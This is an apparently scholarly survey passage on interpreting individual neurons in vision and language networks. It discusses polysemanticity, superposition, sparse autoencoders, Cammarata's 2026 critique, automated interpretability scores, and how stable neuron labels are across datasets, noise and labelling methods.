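A description could state which features may change as well as which must be present. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for both in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. They describe neurons in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys (438 from the early area V1 and 205 from the later area V4), but their procedure closely resembles those used for artificial networks.

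Each neuron has a "digital twin", an artificial network trained to predict how the real neuron responds to pictures. Running 1.2 million ImageNet pictures through the twin identifies the 15 predicted to activate the neuron most and the 15 predicted to activate it least. The model Gemini 3.0 Pro captions each of these pictures in detail, then uses the captions to describe the neuron. Gemini is prompted to describe the features that activate or suppress the neuron, their size and position, and the neuron's invariances, which are properties such as material, lighting or viewpoint that can vary without much effect on the response.

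An image generator then makes new pictures from the description, and the twin predicts the neuron's response to them. For 96.1% of V4 neurons, the best of these pictures had a higher predicted response than 95% of natural pictures. When random pictures replaced the generated ones, this was true of 8.8% of the neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about what activates most of the neurons.

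This result does not test the invariances in the descriptions. Before scoring a generated picture, the software tries many rotations, sizes and positions and keeps the version with the highest predicted response. Lad and colleagues added this step because language models often get a feature's position, size or orientation wrong. The step makes sense for testing whether a description names the right feature, but a neuron that responds to eyes at only one size and angle can pass as easily as one that responds to eyes at any. Counting only the best picture for each neuron also hides the pictures that failed.

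One V4 neuron responds to round, glossy shapes like eyes, against backgrounds of various colours. The generated pictures contained these shapes and activated the neuron strongly, but they didn't fully reproduce the variety of backgrounds. A high score was therefore possible without testing whether the background matters.

The evidence from the twins is also limited. The V1 recordings used greyscale pictures, so they can't show whether those neurons tolerate changes in colour. The V4 twin uses features from a ResNet-50 trained on photographs, so some of the invariances it predicts could come from that network instead of the monkey's brain. The researchers did not show the generated pictures to the monkeys.

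A written list of invariances is easier to check than a bare label because each item can be tested in an experiment. For the eye neuron, a tester could generate the same eye at the same size and angle on ten differently coloured backgrounds, then report the lowest response as well as the average. The tester would also have to check that nothing else in the picture had changed, since image generators don't always follow instructions, as some of MAIA's edits showed.

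## Neurons that respond to more than one thing

Many neurons respond to more than one thing, but even a description that lists a neuron's invariances assumes that the neuron detects only one. Some neurons respond to versions of a concept that look nothing alike, such as the inside and the front of a grocery store. One well-known neuron fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a ResNet-50 responds most strongly to skiing and less strongly to dogs, so its label depends on which pictures the labelling method uses.

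Researchers disagree about whether the cat-and-car neuron responds to some property that cat faces and car fronts share. If it does, it needs a better label, but if it doesn't, a single neuron may be the wrong thing to label.

### Several versions of one concept

Before language models wrote labels, researchers studied neurons by activation maximisation, the search from random noise that Cadena and colleagues later extended to find invariances. The resulting images were often jumbles of colours and repeated fragments. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected that the search was combining several kinds of picture in one image, so they ran a separate search for each kind.

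"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" searched for several different images that strongly activate the same neuron. For the "bell pepper" output neuron, it took the roughly 1,300 training pictures of that category and recorded how a late layer of an AlexNet responded to each. It reduced these responses to points on a plane, where pictures that the network treats alike lie close together, and divided the points into ten clusters. Each search started from the average of the 15 pictures nearest the centre of one cluster, which looked like a coloured blur. The ten resulting images included a single red pepper, several yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the searches produced rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shop front seen from the car park. The network was more confident in labelling some of the fruit images "custard apple" or "fig" than "grocery store".

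A grocery store neuron is easy to describe because people chose the category and its name covers every version. Hidden neurons have no given name. Nguyen and colleagues applied the method to them too, using the 1,000 pictures out of 50,000 that activated each neuron most. They found neurons with several facets in every layer, and more facets in later layers. If a hidden neuron responded to both fruit stalls and shop fronts, but slightly more strongly to fruit, a method that uses only the top 15 pictures might well label it "fruit".

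The number of clusters is set in advance, so ten pictures are not evidence of ten facets. The differences between the pictures also don't show whether the neuron responds to peppers regardless of colour or combines separate detectors for red and green ones.

### What happens below the highest activations

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, asked how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from the pictures that labelling methods use. They set the output of each neuron in a ResNet-50 to zero, one neuron at a time, and recorded how this changed the network's accuracy and loss on every picture in ImageNet's validation set. The impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$ on picture $x$ is the average of the two changes, each as a fraction of the network's total. With the pictures in order of activation, highest first, the share of the impact that falls on the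 top fraction $\beta$ is

$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta|D|}|I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x\in D}|I_k(x)|}$$

where $|D|$ is the number of pictures. If every picture mattered equally, the top 10% would carry 10% of the impact.

| Pictures with the highest activation | First layer | Last stage | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
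| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN bases each description on 15 pictures, and CLIP-Dissect uses 100 pictures to choose its words. A picture among the top 100 has about 7.6 times the average impact, but there are 49,900 other pictures.

These figures probably understate how important the top pictures are. Suppose a neuron outputs about 2 on ordinary pictures and 10 on wheels. Setting it to zero removes the 2 from every picture, much like deleting a bias, and the resulting errors count as impact even though they are unrelated to what the neuron detects. The formula also adds up absolute values, so small changes in opposite directions accumulate instead of cancelling. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced neurons' outputs in CLIP with averages instead of zero, accuracy fell mainly on the pictures with the largest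 effects, though they counted only one route to the output.

Besides the ablation results, the responses of individual neurons are a reason to look at lower activations. In the last stage of the ResNet-50, neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, though to different kinds of bird at different strengths. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at the top of its range and to dog-like animals lower down, so the pictures that activate it most would not reveal its response to those animals.

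### Weighted sums and separate formulas

Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3×dog + 2×cat. The sum predicts an activation for any picture $x$:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present. A picture with probabilities of 0.9 for a dog and 0.1 for a cat gets 2.7 + 0.2 = 2.9. One with 0.05 for a dog and 0.95 for a cat gets 2.05.

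The fitting starts with a table of these probabilities, one for each pair of concept and picture in the probing dataset. They come from human labels where those exist and otherwise from SigLIP, the CLIP-like model. Oikarinen and Weng pass each similarity between picture and text through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Unlike in CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities for one picture need not sum to 1, so "dog" and "snow" can both be probable. They adjust the sigmoid on ImageNet pictures, counting a picture of a poodle as also showing a dog and an animal.

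The next step looks for weights that reproduce the neuron's average activation $q_j$ on each picture $j$ while leaving most concepts out:

$$\min_w\;\sum_j\Big(\sum_i w_iP_{ij}-q_j\Big)^2+\lambda\Big(0.99\sum_i|w_i|+0.005\sum_i w_i^2\Big)$$

$P_{ij}$ is the table's entry for concept $i$ and picture $j$. The penalty on $|w_i|$ pushes most weights to exactly zero, and $\lambda$ controls its strength. Using the penalty alone to get down to about five concepts proved unstable, so a greedy search makes the final selection. At each step it tries the ten available concepts with the highest weights, adds the one that most improves the prediction when combined with those already chosen, and refits the weights without the penalty. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if adding another would improve the prediction too little. The fit uses 70% of the pictures, with 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

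For the skiing neuron, the sum begins 2.78×snowmobile + 2.60×ski + 1.97×sled. The weights show which concepts activate the neuron more, which an OR formula can't do. But the sum assumes that the concepts' effects add up. For example, 3×dog + 2×cat predicts that a picture of a dog beside a cat will activate the neuron more than a picture of either animal alone, which would be wrong for a neuron that responds to fur. The sum also can't show whether dogs and cats are two separate triggers or two examples of one.

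Clustered Compositional Explanations, a 2023 extension of Mu and Andreas's logical formulas, describes a neuron's strong and weak activations separately. It uses a clustering algorithm to divide the activations into ranges, then searches for the formula that best matches the pixels whose activation falls in each range. For the skiing neuron, such a method might return "ski OR sled" for the highest range and "dog" for a lower one. La Rosa and Gilpin's open-vocabulary method divides activations in the same way. This makes it easy to see when a neuron responds to different things at different strengths, but it gives each neuron several labels. The labels for weak ranges also need care, because weak activations can cover most of a picture, and large, common things such as walls and sky then tend to match well whatever the neuron detects.

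### More features than neurons

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and Olah and colleagues made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. The usual explanation became superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains the advantage by noting that a network of 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron represented only one.

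Four neurons that are either on (1) or off (0) are enough to show the trick. Cat faces switch on neurons 1 and 2, car fronts switch on neurons 1 and 3, and four more features use the four remaining pairs. That makes six features in four neurons. A neuron in the next layer can still pick out cat faces by computing

$$\max(0,\;a_1+a_2-1)$$

which is 1 for a cat face and 0 for any of the other five features. The price is occasional confusion. If a car front appears together with the feature that uses neurons 2 and 4, all four neurons are on and the network "detects" a cat that isn't there. When features rarely occur together, this costs little.

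Neuron 1 responds to three unrelated features, and the network would work equally well if cat faces shared the neuron with violins. On this view, no better label for the neuron exists, and researchers should look for combinations of neurons instead.

A neuron can also respond to several things without any superposition. The rotation experiment of Bau, Zhou and colleagues turned every neuron in a layer into a mixture without adding any features. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* raises the possibility that a network uses a limited number of concepts that people don't recognise. In the commenter's example, the pictures or texts that activate a direction tracking entropy would look like a random assortment to a researcher who knows little thermodynamics.

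### Finding the combinations with sparse autoencoders

The main tool for finding such combinations is the sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a layer's activations $a$ from a much longer list of features $z$:

$$z=\max(0,\;W_e\,a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d\,z+b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants to minimise $\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many features at a time. Some versions limit the number of active features directly. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction in which one feature changes the activations. In the four-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would have six features, with the cat-face feature in the direction $(1,1,0,0)$.

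*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that autoencoders split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into features whose meanings are more uniform. In the FaCT study, volunteers found an autoencoder's features far easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, got a similar result with a simpler method. They took an early layer of 256 neurons in a ResNet-50 trained to classify CIFAR-10's small pictures, grouped pictures by the layer's response to them, and used the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how much its top five pictures resembled each other, measured with a model of human perception. The directions scored higher than single neurons and the autoencoder they tried. The average score was about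 the same with 128, 256 or 512 directions. The result with 512 is the interesting one for superposition because the layer has half that many neurons.

Part of this advantage comes from the method, because grouping pictures that a layer treats alike makes a direction's top pictures likely to look alike. The advantage was also largest when the researchers judged similarity by colour and smallest when they judged it by category. Still, the result is compatible with the rotation experiment. Neurons match concepts better than random directions do, but directions found by a search can match them better than neurons do.

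### The case that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original example, withdrew it in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay argues that the field, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Cammarata, now at the AI company Goodfire, calls it a working hypothesis.

The journalist 高 (2026) describes the new tests in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. The old synthetic pictures came from unconstrained searches for the highest activation, which pick up whiskers and fur because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow the way real pictures activate the network. They also looked at the neuron's negative pole, the inputs that push its sum furthest below zero before the non-linearity cuts it off. They found V shapes at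 the positive pole, including the pointed face of a fox, jets of flame, the noses of cars and the spray from a fireboat. They found round things at the negative pole, including balls, round faces and wheels.

This is a better label than "cats and cars" if it holds up, because it also predicts the fox and the fireboat. But the evidence for it comes mostly from pictures at the two extremes, which are of little use for measuring recall. Many photographs contain a V, from open books to roads that run to the horizon. Researchers could test the label with artificial drawings, as they did with the curve detectors, by drawing plain Vs at different angles and sizes and checking whether they activate the neuron. Synthetic pictures also require some caution. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* summarises experiments in which its researchers built accurate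 networks whose synthetic pictures were nearly arbitrary and could have no meaningful connection to what the network computed.

The second classic case is a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. According to 高, tracing and ablation showed that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, as both dogs and cars often do in photographs.

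When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that others had since introduced to help deep layers learn, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is evidence that the hard-to-interpret neurons were not inevitable. The original network's neurons remain just as hard to label, however, and the original architecture still produces hard-to-interpret deep layers when Cammarata retrains it.

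Two experiments bear on superposition more directly, since the theory predicts that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated features in the same neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, but not to mixtures of unrelated things. According to 高, the team also cut layer 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. No connection bypasses this layer, so all information had to pass through the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable. One replaced ten curve detectors for different angles, and two responded to circles.

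The range of sizes is the more convincing of the two. Superposition helps only when features rarely occur together, as the four-neuron example showed, but curves and circles occur together in most photographs. A network with too few neurons at that layer would therefore benefit from merging its curve detectors, even if it used superposition elsewhere.

For the mixtures that remain, Cammarata proposes a cause called recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends its responses to related things during training. The example is a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually responds to broccoli. Each step makes sense, though flowers and broccoli look unrelated without the steps between them. But a long enough chain of sensible steps can connect almost any two things, so the explanation needs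 evidence from tracking neurons during training. Cammarata reports such evidence for the least legible neurons in a retrained InceptionV1, which extended their responses to neighbouring features. Even with this explanation, the label "rapeseed flowers" would not lead a reader to expect a response to broccoli.

高 reports that the autoencoder features the team examined responded several times more broadly than the neurons they came from. This conflicts with the earlier studies, which found that learned features were more uniform than neurons. The studies used different networks and measures, and none shows that autoencoders always help or always harm.

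### Replies, and evidence from language models

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports some of the reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Both objections concern the essay's promises for large models and do not address the V shape.

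Most of the follow-up work is on language models, where Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges in the essay that these shares depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation is included. Its companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes the more cautious claim that, in the one model examined, most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were "genuinely polysemantic".

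Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Differences in both the networks and the measures may explain why this looks like the opposite of the ResNet-50 result, where the top 2% of pictures accounted for a tenth of the impact. They removed many weak activations at once and measured the net change in loss, so small effects could cancel. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal on 23 models. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or part of a word) but a larger number, rising from about 14,000 to 286,000 in the Gemma 3 family. The 90% estimate has yet to be tested.

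Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Its triggers would look arbitrary in a list, but its effect on the output is consistent. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Vision researchers could check whether the ResNet-50's neuron 136 pushes the network towards the same categories when it fires on dogs as when it fires on skis.

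Both sides may be partly right about transformers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running vectors that carry information between layers, where the need for compression is greatest. Linsefors does not expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. An autoencoder trained on the running vectors could then be useful even if the neurons didn't need one.

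### Measuring interpretability across many networks

In 2023 Zimmermann and other researchers tested whether newer architectures make neurons easier to interpret. They showed paid participants nine pictures that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it more. Guessing would give an average score of 0.5. The study applied this test to 767 neurons in nine models and cost at least $12,000. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, larger models and more data did not make single neurons easier to interpret, and may have made them harder.

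Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, then replaced the participants with software. DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two pictures look to people, compares each new picture $q$ with the strongly activating set $E^+$ and the weakly activating set $E^-$. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity of $q$ to a set, the probability of a correct choice between the strongly activating picture $q^+$ and the weakly activating picture $q^-$ is

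$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of $p$ over 20 such choices.

The score correlated with the human results at 0.80 for single neurons, close to the maximum of 0.82 that random variation in the human answers would allow. To test whether the score could also predict new results, the researchers picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring neurons in each of two networks, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and a ResNet-50, and tested them on 236 people. In GoogLeNet, the average machine score was 0.99 for the high-scoring group and 0.63 for the low-scoring group, and the human scores were close to these predictions.

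They then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models, and estimated that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Average scores per model ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. Models that classified pictures more accurately tended to have less interpretable neurons, and the same trade-off appeared within single models during training. According to 高, however, Cammarata holds that better models are easier to interpret.

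The two claims can both be true because they rest on different measures. The machine score measures whether a neuron's pictures look alike, and a neuron with two unrelated triggers can pass. Suppose half the strongly activating pictures show cats and half show cars. A new cat picture has a similarity of 0.6 to the cats and 0.2 to everything else, so it averages 0.4 with the strong set and 0.2 with the weak one. A picture that leaves the neuron inactive might average 0.2 with both. The software picks the cat, although no single label fits the neuron. Conversely, a neuron that detected V shapes perfectly could get a low score and still have a one-word description, because V-shaped things such as a fox's face and the spray from a fireboat otherwise look little alike.

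## How far a description depends on the data used to make it

A neuron's weights stay the same once training ends, but its label also depends on the pictures in the probing dataset, the candidate words and any model that writes or scores the label. A different set of photographs could change the label from "wheel" to "plate" even though the neuron is the same, and at least one of those labels would be misleading. Researchers have added noise to the pictures, swapped one dataset for another and resampled to measure how often labels change.

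### Small changes to the pictures

In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added random noise to the probing images and relabelled the neurons of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. The table shows the share of neurons whose label changed at two noise levels, given as standard deviations on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The images look unchanged even at 0.05.

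| Method | Convolutional layer | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 7th | 0% | 0.8% |
| Network Dissection | 10th | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| Network Dissection | 13th (last) | about 6% | about 18% |
| MILAN | 13th (last) | 29% | 42% |

Adding the higher level of noise to only a fifth of the pictures changed 4.5% of Network Dissection's labels in the last layer and 16% of MILAN's.

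The two methods' figures aren't strictly comparable. For Network Dissection, any different word counts as a change. MILAN produces free text, so Srivastava and colleagues read 500 pairs of descriptions, judged which pairs differed in meaning, and used these judgments to set a cut-off on BERTScore. A change from "plants" to "green grass" scores below the cut-off, so it counts as much as a change from "birds" to "human faces". MILAN is probably still less stable, because it uses only 15 exemplars per neuron and a little noise can replace several of them.

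Deliberate changes had a much larger effect. Neuron 191 in the last convolutional layer had the label "bus". After the researchers altered 2,532 of the 63,296 probing images, in ways too small to see, Network Dissection labelled it "bed", with an IoU of 0.17, over four times the usual cut-off. MILAN's description of the same neuron went from "buses" to "beds" after changes to 800 of 36,500 images. In a larger sample of neurons, altering under 10% of the images changed over 80% of Network Dissection's labels in the later layers. Changing a label to a specific new one was harder, and worked for at most 57% of neurons in the last convolutional layer. Labels for objects, parts, scenes and materials could all be changed, while those for colours and textures were harder to change.

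The altered pictures made neuron 191 fire on beds, so "bed" was a fair label for that dataset and doesn't show that "bus" was wrong. But an auditor who relies on pictures supplied by the network's developer could be misled in this way. Checking the network's accuracy on those pictures wouldn't reveal the problem, because accuracy fell by less than 2%. Independent pictures would be safer. The results for random noise are more worrying for ordinary use, because nobody chose that noise to change the labels. They suggest that many neurons have two or more candidate labels with nearly equal scores, so a slight disturbance can change which one ranks first.

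### Two collections of photographs

Choosing a different dataset can change a neuron's description more than noise does. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection twice to a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, once with pictures from ADE20K and once with pictures from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden, the method's standard dataset. For 123 neurons, the best label passed the 0.04 cut-off in both runs. About half of these neurons got very different labels in the two runs (60 according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix).

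| Neuron | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | 0.067 | bus | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

The count uses a loose standard of similarity. It treats "runway" and "airplane" as similar, although the difference matters to someone who wants to know whether neuron 435 fires on the plane or on the tarmac. The label "pool table" looks especially doubtful. Seven neurons got that label with ADE20K, but with Pascal the same seven got seven different labels: airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and TV.

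Descriptions depend on the dataset partly because concepts appear at different frequencies. Dogs are in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. The settings also differ. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. Network Dissection increases the effect of such differences because it always counts the 0.5% of positions with the strongest responses as active, however weak those responses are. If a neuron detects wheels but the dataset contains only kitchens, the top 0.5% will be weak responses to plates and clocks, and "plate" may well pass the cut-off for a label. A dataset that lacks what the neuron detects therefore tends to produce a wrong label rather than no label.

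Polysemantic neurons could also explain the disagreement, since both labels would be correct for a neuron that responds to both tents and buses. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the cut-off for both concepts. But a rare concept can't reach a high IoU. If horses covered 0.01% of the pixels in a dataset, a neuron active on 0.5% of them could score at most 0.02 for "horse", even if it fired on every horse. So the check probably misses some neurons that respond to both concepts.

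Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with pictures similar to those it was trained on. To measure the similarity, they kept the network's features, retrained only its last layer on the probing images to reproduce the original network's answers, and counted how often the answers matched. They matched 75.7% of the time for ADE20K and 63.7% for Pascal, compared with 89.3% for a bird-species network probed with its own test pictures. Probing with similar pictures is a sensible way to find out what a neuron does in normal use, but it doesn't help separate things that always appear together in the training pictures, and it reveals little about how the neuron will behave on other kinds of pictures.

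Language models have the same problem. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Each collection of sentences suggested a simple meaning for the neuron, but the meaning differed across three collections. The paper distinguishes patterns that hold within one dataset from patterns that hold everywhere. Oikarinen and colleagues agree that researchers should confirm a label on several datasets, but they also attribute the problem to looking only at the highest activations. A description that also had to account for weaker activations would be less likely to look right by accident.

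### Words, settings and labelling models

If the vocabulary lacks the right word, more pictures won't help. Räz connects this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, that choosing the best explanation from a list gives no reason to believe it unless there is reason to think the true explanation is on the list. La Rosa and Gilpin call the same limitation a closed-world assumption, and note that it also excludes concepts at a level of detail the annotators didn't mark, such as wheels when they marked only whole cars. Zaigrajew and colleagues' results with LINE give an idea of how often this matters, since the language model's own proposals reportedly beat the starting vocabulary for up to 44% of the neurons in a network. When the researchers let the search run for twenty rounds, some neurons got their best label only after the tenth, so the length of the search also affects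 the result.

A single setting can change a label as much as a new dataset does. One such setting in INVERT is the minimum share of pictures that a label must cover. With no minimum, Bykov and colleagues labelled one neuron in a ResNet-18 "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", with an AUC of 0.96. With a minimum of 1%, they got a formula for public transport and motor vehicles other than cars, with an AUC of 0.82. Both formulas describe the same activations on the same pictures, and which is better depends on whether the reader cares more about precision or recall.

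A neuron's description also depends on the number of pictures used. CLIP-Dissect's label for one ResNet-50 neuron varied among "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage" as the probing dataset grew from 100 to 50,000 pictures, and another neuron's varied among "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". The comparison by Meissen and colleagues showed that labels written by a language model similarly depend on how many exemplars the model is given.

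The model that produces the labels adds its own uncertainty, as Bykov and colleagues point out about CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and FALCON. This uncertainty can go unnoticed if only scores are compared. When La Rosa and Gilpin replaced human masks with masks from a segmentation model, the scores stayed similar but many labels changed.

### What statistics can guarantee

INVERT's significance test was an early safeguard. For one neuron in a vision transformer, a deliberately poor label failed the test (p = 0.35), but several different labels passed (p < 0.005). A significant result therefore shows that a label has some connection with the neuron, but not that it is the best label.

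Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for more. They treat the probing dataset as a random sample from some larger population of pictures, and work out how far a score on the sample can be from the score on the whole population. If the score is AUC, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every concept's measured score is within

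$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

of its true score. Here $n$ is the number of pictures, $|C|$ is the number of concepts in the vocabulary, and $\rho$ is the share of pictures that show the concept.

INVERT's ImageNet experiments used 50,000 pictures and 1,473 concepts. With $\delta=0.05$, a concept in 10% of the pictures has $r\approx0.035$, so a measured AUC of 0.97 means a true AUC of at least 0.93. But most of the concepts were single categories with 50 pictures each. For these, $\rho$ is 0.001 and $r$ is about 0.33, so the same measured AUC guarantees a true AUC of only 0.64, not far above the 0.5 of an unrelated neuron. This is a worst case, and the real error will usually be much smaller. Using four times as many pictures would halve $r$, while a vocabulary ten times as large would raise it by only a tenth, because $r$ depends on the logarithm of $|C|$.

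In simulations, accuracy (the share of pictures on which neuron and concept agree) settled fastest, while AUC and recall settled much more slowly for rare concepts. Accuracy is easy to estimate partly because it barely depends on the label, so settling quickly doesn't make it a good score. If a neuron fires on 1% of pictures and a concept appears in 1%, a perfect label has an accuracy of 100% and a completely wrong one still has 98%.

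Yan and colleagues measure stability directly with the bootstrap. They draw pictures at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, until they have a new dataset of the same size. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original pictures. They label the neuron once with each of 100 such datasets and count how often each label comes up. The table shows how often the most common label appeared and, in brackets, how many labels it took on average to cover 90% of the runs. Both methods used Broden's pictures and concepts.

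| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% (3.1) | 51.2% (5.9) | 53.7% (5.6) |
| Network Dissection | 79.2% (2.1) | 91.3% (1.3) | 27.8% (7.0) |

Even with pictures from the same source, CLIP-Dissect gave a neuron something other than its usual label in a third to a half of the runs. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a switch between near synonyms counts as much as any other change. A high stability score also doesn't prove that the labels are good, since a method that labelled every neuron "depictions" would score 100%.

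Yan and colleagues suggest reporting a set of labels instead of one. A set such as "bus, van, tram" gives more information than "bus" alone, including how uncertain the description is. The procedure adds the most common labels until they account for 95 of the 100 runs, and a theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right concept. For CLIP-Dissect on a ConvNeXt, the 100 runs added only about 30% to the computing time, because the network processes each picture only once.

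The theorem needs strong assumptions. The right concept has to be in the vocabulary, which the bad-lot argument gives reason to doubt, and its true score has to exceed every other concept's by a fixed margin. Many neurons may well fail the second condition, given how easily noise changes their labels. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on the same original pictures, so an unrepresentative sample can bias every run. The larger population also has to be the one the reader cares about. The same neuron could be labeled "pool table" using ADE20K and "horse" using Pascal, each with an excellent guarantee for photographs like those in that dataset.

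The exact search by La Rosa and Gilpin guarantees that no better-scoring formula was missed, but only for the pictures and concepts chosen.

### Why examples never settle on one concept

Suppose that all 15 exemplars of a neuron show the wheel of a car parked in a street. "Wheel", "round object" and "thing near a road" fit every picture equally well. Testing the neuron on pictures of a dinner plate and a traffic light would help to decide between them. If it responds to neither, "round object" and "thing near a road" are poor labels, and "wheel" still fits. However, these pictures can't rule out "wheel with a rubber tyre", or "wheel, except on trams" if none of them shows a tram.

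Adding pictures reduces the number of labels that fit the data, but never to one. A set of $n$ pictures can be divided into those that fit a concept and those that don't in $2^n$ ways, which is 32,768 for 15 pictures and a vast but finite number for 50,000. The number of possible concepts is unlimited, so some of them will always divide the pictures in the same way.

Räz explains the difficulty with the distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning, which goes back to the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The extension is everything the concept applies to, and the meaning is what a person grasps in understanding it, such as that a wheel turns and carries a load. People can label pictures because they already know the meaning, but labelling methods have to infer it from a small part of the extension, which fits many meanings.

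How much this matters depends on the rival labels. Räz's choice between a plane and a shiny tube with horizontal bars is a practical problem, because a picture of a striped metal pipe could settle it. The labels "wheel" and "all the parts of a wheel, joined together" predict the same activations on every picture, so no picture could separate them, but a reader who only wants to know when the neuron fires can use either.

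Räz's main remedy is robustness analysis, an idea from population biology. If several imperfect methods arrive at the same concept by different routes, that concept deserves more confidence. For example, one might compare an image optimised by a search to activate the neuron with a direction computed from a user's own example pictures, since only the first depends on the search. The methods must be independent, though, and many in this field are not. CLIP-Dissect and FALCON both rely on CLIP, so if CLIP confuses wheels with cars, both may give the description "car". The concept that two methods share can also change with the images. For neuron 191, Network Dissection and MILAN both gave buses before the researchers altered the images and beds afterwards.

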